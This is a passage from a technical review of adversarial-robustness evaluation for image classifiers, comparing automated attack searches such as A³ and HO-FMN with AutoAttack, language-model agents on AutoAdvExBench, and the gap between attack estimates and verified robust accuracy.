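A³ then builds a sequence of three attacks. Each attack starts afresh, so the sequence is an ensemble, not a chained attack. In each round, A³ searches for the attack that breaks the most images among those that earlier attacks failed to break. AutoAE uses a similar greedy rule but divides the gain by the number of steps. A³ ignores running time except to reject any attack that exceeds a limit, which was between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image in most of the experiments.

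Each round starts with 64 trials, using settings proposed by the Tree of Parzen Estimators. This method divides the earlier trials into better and worse ones, estimates how often each setting occurs in each group, and favors settings that are common among the better trials and rare among the worse. In one recorded search of 100 trials, it tried APGD 18 times and the less successful NES 7 times. The method beat random search by an average of 1.3 percent on the first nine models, although Yao and colleagues acknowledge that random search can be competitive.

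Running all 64 candidates on 10,000 images would take 640,000 single-image attacks. A³ instead uses successive halving, which drops weak candidates early and tests the rest on more images. Its version keeps a quarter of the candidates at each stage rather than half.

| Stage | Candidates | Images | Attacks on single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |

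The search adds the best of the last four candidates to the sequence. Three rounds take 33,600 single-image attacks, slightly more than the 30,000 needed to run three finished attacks on every test image.

With only 100 images, several candidates often break the same number of them. A³ then ranks the tied candidates by a small term based on cross-entropy. If no candidate breaks any of the remaining images, the choice depends only on this term and is mostly noise, which is why some of the final sequences end with FGSM or DeepFool. The later attacks in a sequence therefore reveal less about a defense than the first one.

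### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defenses. To make the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack for defenses with non-differentiable parts and used its "rand" version for randomized defenses. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for 17 of the defenses, with A³ at its default settings. For the three detectors, the calculation excludes images the detector rejects. "Filters" stands for JPEG compression combined with a reverse sigmoid layer, which comes after the logits and hides the gradient.

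| Type | Defense | Budget | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Gowal | 8/255 | 62.80 | 62.79 |
| | Wu | 8/255 | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| | Zhang (2021) | 0.031 | 59.64 | 59.56 |
| | Carmon | 8/255 | 59.53 | 59.51 |
| | Sehwag | 8/255 | 57.14 | 57.16 |
| Detector | Metzen | 4/255 | 6.17 | 3.04 |
| | Stutz | 0.03 | 77.64 | 39.54 |
| | Hu | 8/255 | 6.25 | 3.07 |
| Randomness | Guo | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
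| | Wu + random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| | Grathwohl + random rotation | 8/255 | 22.29 | 13.45 |
| Gradient masking | Xiao | 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 |
| | Xiao, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 |
| | Xiao, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 |
| | Filters alone | 4/255 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| | Wu + filters | 8/255 | 60.72 | 60.04 |
| | Grathwohl + filters | 8/255 | 15.27 | 5.24 |

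On the five adversarially trained models, all from RobustBench, A³ lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack did, and on Sehwag and colleagues' model it did 0.02 points worse. These differences are uncertain because when Yao and colleagues repeated the search three times, robust accuracy ranged from 0.42 points below AutoAttack's (on Zhang and colleagues' model) to 0.39 points above (on Wu and colleagues'). Most of the attacks the search found were variants of APGD, which AutoAttack already includes, so the search added little.

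Nine of the other defenses in the table lost at least three points. On the seven defenses not in the table, A³ beat AutoAttack by at most 0.33 points. AutoAttack did better on two of these seven, by 0.37 points on a model by Zhang and Wang and by 0.01 on Grathwohl and colleagues' model without additions.

The last two rows of the table show how well the network changes worked. Without the filters, AutoAttack left Wu and colleagues' model with 60.04 percent robust accuracy and Grathwohl and colleagues' model with 5.15 percent. With the filters, A³ left them with 60.04 and 5.24 percent. The filters therefore added almost no robustness to either model, but they made Grathwohl and colleagues' model look ten points more robust when tested with AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues attribute A³'s advantage over AutoAttack mainly to the removal of the reverse sigmoid.

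On randomized defenses, A³ improved on AutoAttack by using slower settings and different losses. Its final attacks took 462 minutes on Wu and colleagues' model with random rotation, compared with 255 for AutoAttack. None of the nine attacks it selected for the three randomized defenses is listed as using cross-entropy, although an attack using cross-entropy was the strongest single attack on every randomized defense that Croce and Hein tested.

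Yao and colleagues report that A³ found 3.0 to 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten defenses, but the two largest improvements required settings above the defaults. Using eight attacks instead of three lowered the robust accuracy of Stutz and colleagues' defense to 26.87 percent and widened the gap below AutoAttack's figure from 38.10 to 50.77 points. For the adversarially trained version of Xiao and colleagues' defense, at a budget of 4/255, raising the time limit to 30 seconds per image allowed A³ to use NES and lowered robust accuracy from 63.56 to 17.70 percent. Finding this attack took 26 hours and running it took 38, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack. At the default settings, A³ still beat AutoAttack by at least three points on nine defenses, but an evaluator would have concluded that this version of Xiao's defense was quite robust.

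Hand-built attacks are still a useful benchmark for automatic ones. Stutz and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of their own defense to 36.9 percent with an attack that seeks confident errors, and to 31.6 percent by adding gradient-free attacks. A³ was weaker than both when it used three attacks and stronger than both when it used eight. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' detector to 0 percent by interpolating between the original image and an adversarial one. A³, which didn't have interpolation among its building blocks, reached 3.07 percent. At 8/255, NES had reduced the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained model to 0.16 percent. When Yao and colleagues removed NES from the pool to see whether A³ could find a substitute, A³ selected Square Attack three times with different losses and reached 2.31 percent.

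A³ is faster than AutoAttack only if the search time is not counted. On Madry and colleagues' model, for instance, the finished attack took 20 minutes, compared with 25 for AutoAttack, but finding it took another 88. Including the search, A³ was slower on all 24 defenses. A shorter search may be good enough, since halving the number of search images raised average robust accuracy on eight models only from 9.96 to 10.12 percent, compared with 12.87 percent under AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues also tried a search space four times as large, padded with random attacks and useless losses. The average rose to 10.30 percent with the usual 64 trials, but was 9.97 percent with 96.

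### How much of this is due to the loss?

Two experiments on the first nine models separate the contributions of the loss and the other settings. In one, Yao and colleagues restricted the search to cross-entropy and $-z_y$ in their untargeted forms. The search score, computed on 100 images, fell by 3.0 percent on average, or about three images. In the other, they kept the original losses of FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW and tuned only the remaining settings. Robust accuracy was on average 5.5 points lower under the best tuned attack than under the best of the four at library defaults. Tuned PGD typically took more and larger steps. Both experiments leave some choice open and they use different pools, so they don't prove that the settings matter more than the loss, but poorly chosen settings clearly weakened the attacks.

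Yao and colleagues also note that the search selected cross-entropy less often than DLR or the margin, and they question using cross-entropy as the default loss. The difference is small across all 72 attacks in the default sequences, where DLR appears 19 times, the margin 17, $-z_y$ 16 and cross-entropy 15. The first attack in each sequence is more informative, since the later ones may be arbitrary. The margin comes first for nine defenses, $-z_y$ for six, DLR for five and cross-entropy for two. FAB, which has its own loss, comes first for the remaining two.

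Part of this difference is only in name. If $-z_y$ uses probabilities instead of logits, it becomes $-p_y$, whose gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y$. On a deterministic model under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD and APGD therefore take the same steps with either loss, apart from rounding errors. The first attack that A³ chose for Xiao and colleagues' model without adversarial training was APGD with $-p_y$. The improvement from 19.82 to 11.11 percent may therefore owe more to the settings than to the formula, although Yao and colleagues credit the loss. The tuning experiment supports this, since PGD alone went from 25.4 to 14.7 percent on the same model while keeping its original loss.

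Stutz and colleagues' detector shows more clearly why the loss can matter. It rejects images to which the model assigns a low highest probability, so the attacker needs an error that is also confident. Suppose an attack on a ten-class model can reach either of two outputs, both with the wrong label:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct class | 0 | 0 |
| Logits of the wrong classes | nine at 5 | one at 4, eight at 0 |
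| Highest probability | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Cross-entropy | 7.20 | 4.15 |
| Margin of logits | 5 | 4 |
| Margin of probabilities | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Cross-entropy and the logit margin are both higher for A, where the model splits its probability among nine wrong classes. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would reject A and accept B. Only the probability margin is higher for B, because it can approach 1 only if a single wrong class gets nearly all the probability. A³ selected this loss for the last of its three attacks, after two runs of Square Attack with DLR. Yao and colleagues also removed the usual cutoff from the margin, so it keeps rising after the label changes.

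None of the building blocks takes the detector into account. A³ adapts only because it counts an image as broken if the model mislabels it *and* the detector accepts it, so losses that produce low-confidence errors score poorly. Hu and colleagues' detector instead favored attacks that produce less confident errors. There the search settled on PGD with a targeted form of $-p_y$, which Yao and colleagues think succeeded because it was too weak to make the model suspiciously confident.

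### Tuning one attack to each model

A³ searches widely but runs only a few trials of each combination of algorithm and loss. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) instead tunes a single attack thoroughly. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, takes gradient steps on the image and, like $\mathrm{APGD}_{\min}$, adjusts the perturbation budget as it goes. At the initial rate of 5 percent, a budget of 0.040 shrinks to 0.038 if the classifier mislabels the image and grows to 0.042 otherwise. The rate decreases during the run, so the budget settles near the decision boundary.

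*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, already allowed the loss, the optimizer and the step-size schedule to be swapped. The 2024 version has 12 configurations, which combine three losses (cross-entropy, the margin and DLR) with four optimizer options. These options are plain gradient descent with either of two schedules, Adam, and AdaMax. Adam and AdaMax adapt their own step sizes.

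For each configuration, Bayesian optimization chooses the numerical settings, such as the initial step size and the momentum. It first tries eight nearly random combinations and records the median size of the perturbations found. It then fits a statistical model that predicts this median for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It next tries the settings with the greatest expected improvement, which depends on both the prediction and its uncertainty. After 32 trials, it keeps the best settings to represent the configuration. One search took 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, so searching all 12 configurations would take about 53 minutes per classifier.

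Mura and colleagues tested the attack on 12 adversarially trained RobustBench models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, using 1,000 images that were not used for tuning. The best configuration used DLR on all nine CIFAR-10 models. On ImageNet, it used the margin loss on two models and DLR on one. The top-ranked configuration lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points compared with FMN at its original settings.

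Most of this reduction seems to come from settings other than the loss. On three CIFAR-10 models, plain gradient descent with the same schedule reached the top three with both the margin and DLR losses, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original settings, margin | Tuned settings, margin | Tuned settings, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-106-16 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
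| Sehwag, ResNet-152 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| Gowal, ResNet-18 | 63.5 | 60.9 | 59.6 |

Tuning the margin attack lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.1 points, and replacing the margin loss with DLR lowered it by another 0.3 to 1.3. The tuned versions also use only the sign of each gradient entry, whereas the original FMN keeps the entries' relative sizes, so tuning may not account for all of the first drop.

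The comparison with APGD depends on how many runs of each attack are counted. Mura and colleagues compare the best of three configurations of their attack with the better of two APGD runs, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR. They report that their attack did better on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The top-ranked configuration alone did better on four models, worse on four and equally well on one. On the three ImageNet models, it beat APGD by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

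A tuned FMN attack is also a faster way to measure robust accuracy at every budget than running APGD repeatedly. On one model, a tuned run on 128 images took about five seconds and found a median perturbation of 0.053. APGD with a binary search over budgets took 15 to 16 seconds to reach 0.054. These times don't include the tuning.

HO-FMN addresses a narrower problem than A³. It can't remove a layer, replace a gradient or switch to a gradient-free method, and all 12 models it was tested on have useful gradients. A³ tunes step counts, step sizes and other parameters along with the loss, so Mura and colleagues' claim that it neglects the settings of its attacks is inaccurate. HO-FMN does search much more closely within each configuration.

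### Language models that write the attack

Both tools combine parts that people have programmed in advance. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their search space is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack. A language-model agent can read a defense's code and write, run and revise programs, so it could in principle write the missing parts itself. For example, it could write a differentiable replacement for an unusual preprocessing step, include the detector in the loss, or implement Tramèr and colleagues' interpolation.

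*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents attack 75 implementations of image-classifier defenses. Of these, 51 are original research code or independent reimplementations of defenses from 46 papers. The other 24 are short, clear rewrites of published defenses, used as exercises in a Google self-study course. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable papers but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each.

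The agent receives the defense's code, a permitted budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 modified images. Giving it the defense's paper as well didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the modified images is less than half its accuracy on the unchanged ones. The agent can use any method, because the benchmark checks only the returned images.

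In the version published in July 2025, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87 percent of the exercises and 37 percent of the real implementations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 79 percent and 30 percent, respectively. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well on the exercises, at 75 percent, but broke only 13 percent of the real implementations. The gap between exercises and real implementations suggests that the agents could attack a defense when its code was clean and struggled mainly with the code itself. These are the latest scores available here for comparison with the search tools, and they are of little use for judging newer language models.

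The 37 percent figure also somewhat understates the agents' success, because some defenses may be impossible to break by this definition. TRADES, an adversarially trained model by Zhang and colleagues, labels 85.4 percent of the unchanged images correctly, so an attack would have to reduce its accuracy to below half that, 42.7 percent. The best agent in the March 2025 version reduced it only to 57.2 percent. Even Gowal and colleagues' much longer attack on a model by the same group would not have counted as a success.

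The March version also shows at which of four successive steps the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code at the time, ran the defense on an image for 31 of the 51 implementations, made it differentiable for 22, took one gradient step with FGSM for 13, and extended this to PGD for 11.

In many failures at the first step, the agent couldn't convert preprocessing written in ordinary Python into array operations. It also abandoned correct versions of some randomized defenses because their outputs didn't match exactly. At the second step, the usual obstacle was a component without a straightforward differentiable version. In one case, the agent wrapped the whole component in a block and gave it a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless for the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, because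 the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

Carlini and colleagues found that giving the agent a paper describing a successful attack on the defense did not improve its success rate much. Dividing the task into steps helped more. Three language models broke no defense in eight attempts when simply asked to write an attack, but they broke three defenses between them when allowed up to 30 rounds of debugging.

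An agent could prepare an unfamiliar defense for a search tool to attack. A³ can try 64 versions of an attack in each round, but someone first has to give it a working PyTorch model whose layers it can manipulate. In the March experiment, the agent produced a working version of 31 defenses and a differentiable version of 22, yet broke only 11. Square Attack needs only the forward pass, so it could have run on all 31. AutoAttack or A³ could have attacked the 22 differentiable ones, where the agent's own PGD often failed because the agent didn't detect gradient masking.

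## How far does the estimate fall when the same model is attacked in different ways?

Most of the methods described so far were tested on different models, so their reductions aren't directly comparable. But some models appear in several studies, with the same test images and almost always the same perturbation budget. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for ten of these models. "Best standard loss" is the lowest result from cross-entropy, margin and DLR. Three of the models are by Wu and colleagues and are identified by their accuracy on unchanged images.

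| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Best standard loss | Best searched loss | AutoAttack | A³ | CAA | AutoAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$\ell_\infty$, 8/255** | | | | | | | | |
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.85 | 60.60 | 59.80 | 59.53 | 59.51 | 59.38 | 59.38 |
| Wang (2019) | 87.50 | 61.74 | 58.12 | 57.23 | 56.29 | – | 56.29 | 56.20 |
| Wu | 85.36 | 58.86 | 56.80 | 56.32 | 56.17 | – | 56.15 | 56.11 |
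| Hendrycks | 87.11 | 57.20 | 56.39 | 55.13 | 54.92 | – | 54.69 | – |
| Engstrom | 87.03 | 51.77 | 51.77 | 50.07 | 49.25 | – | 49.18 | – |
| Gowal | 89.48 | – | – | – | 62.80 | 62.79 | 62.77 | 62.79 |
| Wu | 88.25 | – | – | – | 60.04 | 60.01 | 60.04 | 60.00 |
| Zhang (2021) | 89.36 | – | – | – | 59.64 | 59.56 | – | 59.18 |
| **$\ell_2$, 0.5** | | | | | | | | |
| Wu | 88.51 | 74.73 | 73.91 | 73.69 | 73.66 | – | 73.66 | 73.66 |
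| Sehwag | 89.52 | 74.15 | 74.09 | 73.48 | 73.39 | – | – | 73.38 |

Xia and colleagues measured the three single-loss columns with 100 steps of PGD or APGD. The CAA figures are for chains searched separately for each model. Mao and colleagues report these figures for the models by Carmon, Hendrycks and Engstrom. Liu and colleagues collected the rest. Mao and colleagues list Engstrom's model only as standard adversarial training, but its AutoAttack figure matches the one Croce and Hein published for that model.

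Every figure covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image, but the attacks differ in other ways. AutoAttack uses about 50 times as many gradient computations as a single 100-step run. AutoAE applies one fixed ensemble for each norm, while A³ starts a new search for every model. The searched losses used on the 85.36-percent Wu model and the two $\ell_2$ models came from searches on those same models, while those used on the other four models came from searches on different models.

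### What each change contributes

The next table covers the five $\ell_\infty$ models that have figures for single losses, AutoAttack and at least one automatic method. It divides each model's total reduction, in points, into three steps. The last step ends at the lowest figure from A³, CAA or AutoAE.

| Model | Cross-entropy to best standard loss | Best standard loss to AutoAttack | AutoAttack to lowest automatic result |
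|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 1.25 | 1.07 | 0.15 |
| Wang (2019) | 3.62 | 1.83 | 0.09 |
| Wu (85.36) | 2.06 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Hendrycks | 0.81 | 1.47 | 0.23 |
| Engstrom | 0.00 | 2.52 | 0.07 |
| Average | 1.55 | 1.50 | 0.12 |

Robust accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average. About half of the drop came from no longer using cross-entropy, and nearly all the rest came from switching to AutoAttack. Assembling the attack automatically accounted for 4 percent of the total drop. The two $\ell_2$ models lost only 1.07 and 0.77 points over all three steps.

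The benefit of switching from cross-entropy to another loss varies most between models. It was 3.62 points on Wang and colleagues' model, but on Engstrom and colleagues' model cross-entropy was the best of the three standard losses. Yao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training with cross-entropy can make a model resist attacks that use it without resisting attacks that use other losses. This may partly explain the result on Wang's model, but Engstrom's model is also adversarially trained and shows no such effect.

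On the five models, losses found by automatic search lowered robust accuracy by 1.03 points more than the best standard loss did, closing about two thirds of the gap between that loss and AutoAttack. Automatic search therefore makes a single run considerably stronger but adds little once AutoAttack has run.

The smallest differences in the table mean little. A³ beat AutoAttack on Carmon's model by two images in one run, but in its two other runs it left 59.54 percent of images correctly classified, one image more than AutoAttack did. Yao and colleagues point out that models like Carmon's change only the training procedure. These models have no filter, detector or random component for an adaptive attack to work around.

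### How much is only extra computation?

Compared with an attack that uses a standard loss, AutoAttack adds a loss, targets individual classes, includes two other search methods and runs much longer. Mao and colleagues tested several attacks of intermediate length on three of the same models, which helps to separate the effects of these changes. The table combines their results with those of Xia and colleagues. The second column gives the number of gradient computations per image.

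| Attack | Computations | Carmon | Hendrycks | Engstrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 61.85 | 57.20 | 51.77 |
| APGD, ten restarts | 1,000 | 61.29 | 56.76 | 51.27 |
| APGD, BS5 | 100 | 59.80 | 55.17 | 50.12 |
| FAB | 1,350 | 60.12 | 55.27 | 49.81 |
| ODI-PGD, 20 restarts | 3,200 | 59.61 | 54.94 | 49.37 |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 59.53 | 54.92 | 49.25 |
| CAA, transferred chain | 800 | 59.45 | 54.82 | 49.18 |

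Running APGD with ten restarts lowered these models' robust accuracy by only 0.44 to 0.56 points compared with the shorter run, despite using ten times the computation. Mao and colleagues don't name the loss for this attack, but it was presumably cross-entropy. Replacing cross-entropy with BS5 lowered robust accuracy much more, by 1.65 to 2.05 points, without additional steps.

ODI-PGD, which repeats one attack from deliberately varied starting points, came within 0.12 points of AutoAttack on all three models. Reaching AutoAttack's level on an ordinary robust model therefore doesn't require combining different attacks. The 1.50 points in the previous table measure the benefit of a longer and more varied attack, and only part of that benefit comes from using several losses. ODI-PGD did somewhat worse on two less standard models, leaving robust accuracy 0.31 points (Ding) and 0.47 points (Grathwohl)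 above AutoAttack's figure.

Again, the transferred chain's main advantage over AutoAttack is that it needs less computation, which is of little use to an evaluator who already has AutoAttack's result.

### The same comparison on a detector

The estimate falls much further for the detector by Stutz and colleagues, which rejects low-confidence images. In Yao and colleagues' tests, its robust accuracy was 77.64 percent under AutoAttack, 39.54 percent under A³ with three attacks and 26.87 percent with eight. The three-attack version took 404 minutes, including the search, and the eight-attack version took 864. On the adversarially trained models in the first table, the weakest attack was within six points of the strongest, so doubling the time could hardly have lowered the estimate this much.

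These percentages aren't on quite the same scale as the others. The budget was 0.03, slightly below 8/255, and robust accuracy has a different definition when a model can refuse to answer. Let $g$ be 1 if the detector accepts an image and 0 if it rejects it, and let $e$ be 1 if the model's label is wrong. With $x_n$ for the original image and $x'_n$ for the attacked one, Yao and colleagues compute

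$$\mathrm{RA}=1-\frac{\sum_n \max\{e(x_n)\,g(x_n),\ e(x'_n)\,g(x'_n)\}}{\sum_n \max\{g(x_n),\ g(x'_n)\}}$$

The numerator of the error rate counts images for which the detector accepts a wrongly labeled version. The denominator leaves out images for which the detector rejects both the original and the attacked version. For example, suppose the detector accepts 80 of 100 original images, all correctly labeled, and rejects both versions of the other 20. If the attack finds wrongly labeled versions that the detector accepts for 40 of those 80, the error rate is 40/80 and robust accuracy is 50 percent. Dividing by all 100 images would give a robust accuracy of 60 percent.

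The difference in scale is far too small to explain a drop of 38 or 51 points. AutoAttack's losses don't favor confident errors, and the detector rejects most errors made with low confidence. On the ordinary robust models, any wrong label counts as a successful attack, so AutoAttack has no comparable weakness there.

An average over both kinds of model would therefore mislead. Across all 24 defenses in Yao and colleagues' main comparison, A³ lowered robust accuracy by an average of 4.0 points more than AutoAttack did. But the median difference was 0.4 points, and the average for the five adversarially trained RobustBench models was 0.02. Only three of the 24 defenses had a difference within a point of the overall average.

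The average also depends on how long the search runs on a few defenses. Yao and colleagues ran a longer search on two, Stutz's detector and the adversarially trained version of Xiao's defense. Using the longer results raises the average from 4.0 to 6.4 points, even though the results for the other 22 defenses stay the same. A different selection of defenses could also produce a very different average.

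### AutoAttack and the best known figures on RobustBench

In January 2022, Liu and colleagues took from RobustBench AutoAttack's estimate and the lowest known estimate for each of 45 leading models. The two estimates were identical for 34 models, and the largest difference was 0.15 points, on Carmon's model.

Those 34 ties made AutoAttack look better than it was, because a tie can mean only that nobody has reported a stronger attack. After the tests with AutoAE, 11 remained. The table below shows the gaps, in points, between AutoAttack's figure and the lowest one when AutoAE's results are included.

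| Leaderboard | Models | Median gap | Largest gap | Model with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 20 | 0.055 | 0.46 | Zhang (2021) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 15 | 0 | 3.28 | Rice |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | Cui |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 0.36 | 1.44 | Wong |

Among the models leading the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard in January 2022, the typical gap was five or six images out of 10,000. A model added since then could have a larger gap if its design differs more from plain adversarial training.

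AutoAE's $\ell_2$ ensemble produced the largest gap, the unconfirmed drop on Rice's model. That drop is more than 30 times the next largest gap on that leaderboard (0.10 points), so it is weak evidence of a general weakness in AutoAttack.

The gaps on ImageNet are more credible because all five models have one. Mao and colleagues also found larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to ImageNet's larger images and more numerous classes, which let attacks differ more, but they didn't test this explanation.

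The 0.46-point gap on Zhang's model may come from a small difference in budget. Yao and colleagues tested the model at 0.031, while Liu and colleagues list it under 8/255, which is about 0.0314. On the seven CIFAR-10 models that Xia and colleagues tested at several budgets, robust accuracy under the best searched losses fell by 8.8 to 11.7 points when the budget rose from 8/255 to 10/255. At that rate, raising the budget from 0.031 to 8/255 would lower it by 0.4 to 0.6 points, which could account for the whole gap.

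Liu and colleagues state, though, that they matched the budget to each defense, and A³'s three runs support this. At a budget of 0.031, those runs left 59.22, 59.32 and 59.56 percent robust accuracy, compared with 59.18 for AutoAE and 59.64 for AutoAttack, so most of the gap is probably real.

### Do the gaps change the ranking?

A stronger attack changes the order of two models only if it lowers the leading model's robust accuracy more than the other's, by a margin larger than the lead. On the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard of January 2022, the median lead over the next model was 0.44 points under AutoAttack, eight times the median gap.

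Replacing AutoAttack's figures with the lowest known ones reverses two pairs of neighbors among the 45 models and leaves the rest of the order unchanged:

- On CIFAR-10, Zhang's model was 0.11 points ahead of Carmon's under AutoAttack. With the lowest figures, it is 0.20 points behind.
- On ImageNet, Wong's model was 0.92 points ahead of the lowest-ranked model by Salman and colleagues. It is also 0.20 points behind with the lowest figures.

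The ImageNet reversal depends on only ten of the 5,000 test images, but it persisted when Liu and colleagues ran AutoAE on all 50,000. Wong's model had 24.42 percent robust accuracy and Salman's had 24.68 percent.

The CIFAR-10 reversal is weaker evidence about attacks. If AutoAttack's figure for Zhang's model comes from a budget of 0.031, as in Yao and colleagues' test, raising the budget to 8/255 would probably have put the model behind Carmon's without any stronger attack. Rounding the budget from 8/255 to 0.031 can affect the order of two similarly robust models as much as choosing a different attack ensemble.

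At the top of the $\ell_2$ leaderboard, Gowal's model kept second place, but its lead over Rebuffi's fell from 11 images to one. No two of the five CIFAR-100 models swapped places. These counts leave out Liu and colleagues' doubtful figure of 46.3 percent for the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ model. If that figure were correct, the model would drop from first to last among the 20.

The choice of test images also makes leads of 0.1 or 0.2 points uncertain, whichever attack is used. If a model has a robust accuracy of 60 percent on 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.5 points when estimating its accuracy on new images of the same kind. Comparing two models on the same images removes some of this uncertainty, because models often fail on the same ones, but a lead of 11 or 20 images could still easily reverse on another test set.

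Using a weak attack distorts comparisons between models far more than using AutoAttack instead of AutoAE. Under APGD with cross-entropy, Carmon's and Wang's models have almost the same robust accuracy, at 61.85 and 61.74 percent, and Wang's is 2.88 points ahead of Wu's model with 85.36 percent clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, Carmon's model is 3.24 points ahead of Wang's, and Wang's lead over Wu's shrinks to 0.12 points. These differences hardly change under AutoAE, with Carmon's model 3.18 points ahead of Wang's and Wang's 0.09 points ahead of Wu's.

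## How close is the lowest estimate to the true robust accuracy?

The previous section's lowest estimate of robust accuracy for Carmon and colleagues' model is 59.38 percent. Of the 10,000 test images, the model mislabels 1,031 without any attack, and attacks have found adversarial examples for another 3,031. If these examples are valid, the true robust accuracy on this test set is at most 59.38 percent. It could be lower, because some of the remaining 5,938 images may have adversarial examples that no attack has found.

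### Searching on the test images

Searching for attacks on the test images can't push a deterministic model's measured robust accuracy on those images below the true value. Each valid adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image, even if the attacker tried a million loss functions and only one succeeded. Tuning a classifier on its test images, by contrast, makes its accuracy there look better than it would be elsewhere.

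Choosing a loss on the same images used to evaluate it can make the search method look more general than it is. Suppose 20 losses are equally good, and the number of images each breaks in a sample of 1,000 varies by chance with a standard deviation of five. The best of the 20 will then break about nine more images than the average loss, which looks like a gain of 0.9 points. All the broken images still count against the model, but the winning loss would have no advantage on new images.

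Comparing two models is also unfair if only one of them was attacked with a long search. Both estimates are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the model given the longer search will tend to look less robust.

### When a counted success is not a failure of the model

The argument requires valid adversarial examples and a deterministic model. Suppose a model with a random element mislabels an image in 1 percent of evaluations. An attacker who evaluates the image 100 times has a $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent, chance of seeing at least one wrong label. Counting the image as broken would then be misleading, so the evaluator should instead measure how often the model mislabels the final image in new evaluations after the attack. The same applies if the attacker picks the most successful of several candidates, because part of that candidate's apparent success is luck.

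If an attack runs on a modified copy of the network, the evaluator has to recheck the adversarial images on the original model, as A³ does. Storing an image with 256 levels per color channel also rounds each value by up to half a level. This rounding can restore the correct label if the adversarial example lies just across the decision boundary, so the evaluator should check the image in the form the model will receive.

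A mistake in the projection can also let an attack exceed the perturbation budget. Measuring the final perturbation separately from the attack code, and checking that all pixel values are in the valid range, guards against this. Liu and colleagues' doubtful figure of 46.3 percent may result from such a mistake.

When a defense includes a detector, counting every wrong label as a successful attack also makes robust accuracy look too low. If an attack causes wrong labels on 60 of 100 images and the detector rejects 50 of those 60, this count gives a robust accuracy of 40 percent, although only ten errors got past the detector.

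### Why agreement among attacks is weak evidence

If several strong attacks all stop near 59 percent, it is tempting to conclude that few adversarial examples remain. A method that ecologists use to count animals shows what this conclusion assumes. They catch two samples and estimate the whole population from the number of animals that appear in both. Suppose attack A breaks 400 images, attack B breaks 390, and 380 of these are the same. The estimated number of vulnerable images is

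$$\frac{400\times 390}{380}\approx 411$$

Together the attacks have broken 410 of an estimated 411 vulnerable images, but the estimate assumes that the attacks succeed independently of each other. If both follow gradients, and the gradients are useless on another 200 vulnerable images, both attacks fail on all 200 and the estimate is still 411.

The defense by Xiao and colleagues comes close to this situation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient-based attacks on a model that uses this defense. The best version of APGD scored 95.8 percent on the index later called the Attack Optimality Index, nearly matching the combined result of every attack in the pool. But in an earlier test on another model with the same defense, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 12 points below what the best gradient attack achieved.

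### What exact verification found

Verification gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving that some images have no adversarial example within the budget. The share of images with such a proof is the verified accuracy. True robust accuracy lies between the verified accuracy and the attack's estimate, so it is known exactly when the two are equal.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified networks built from ReLUs, units that output $y=\max(x,0)$. Their program first computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the input $x$ of each unit over all permitted images. If $u\le 0$, the unit always outputs 0, and if $l\ge 0$, it always outputs $x$. Both cases are linear. Otherwise the unit can switch, and the program adds a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

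$$y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\ge 0$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=3$, for example, $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and $a=1$ forces $y=x$. The constraints therefore describe the network exactly. A solver then looks for a permitted image that gives some wrong class a higher logit than the correct one. It either finds such an image, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

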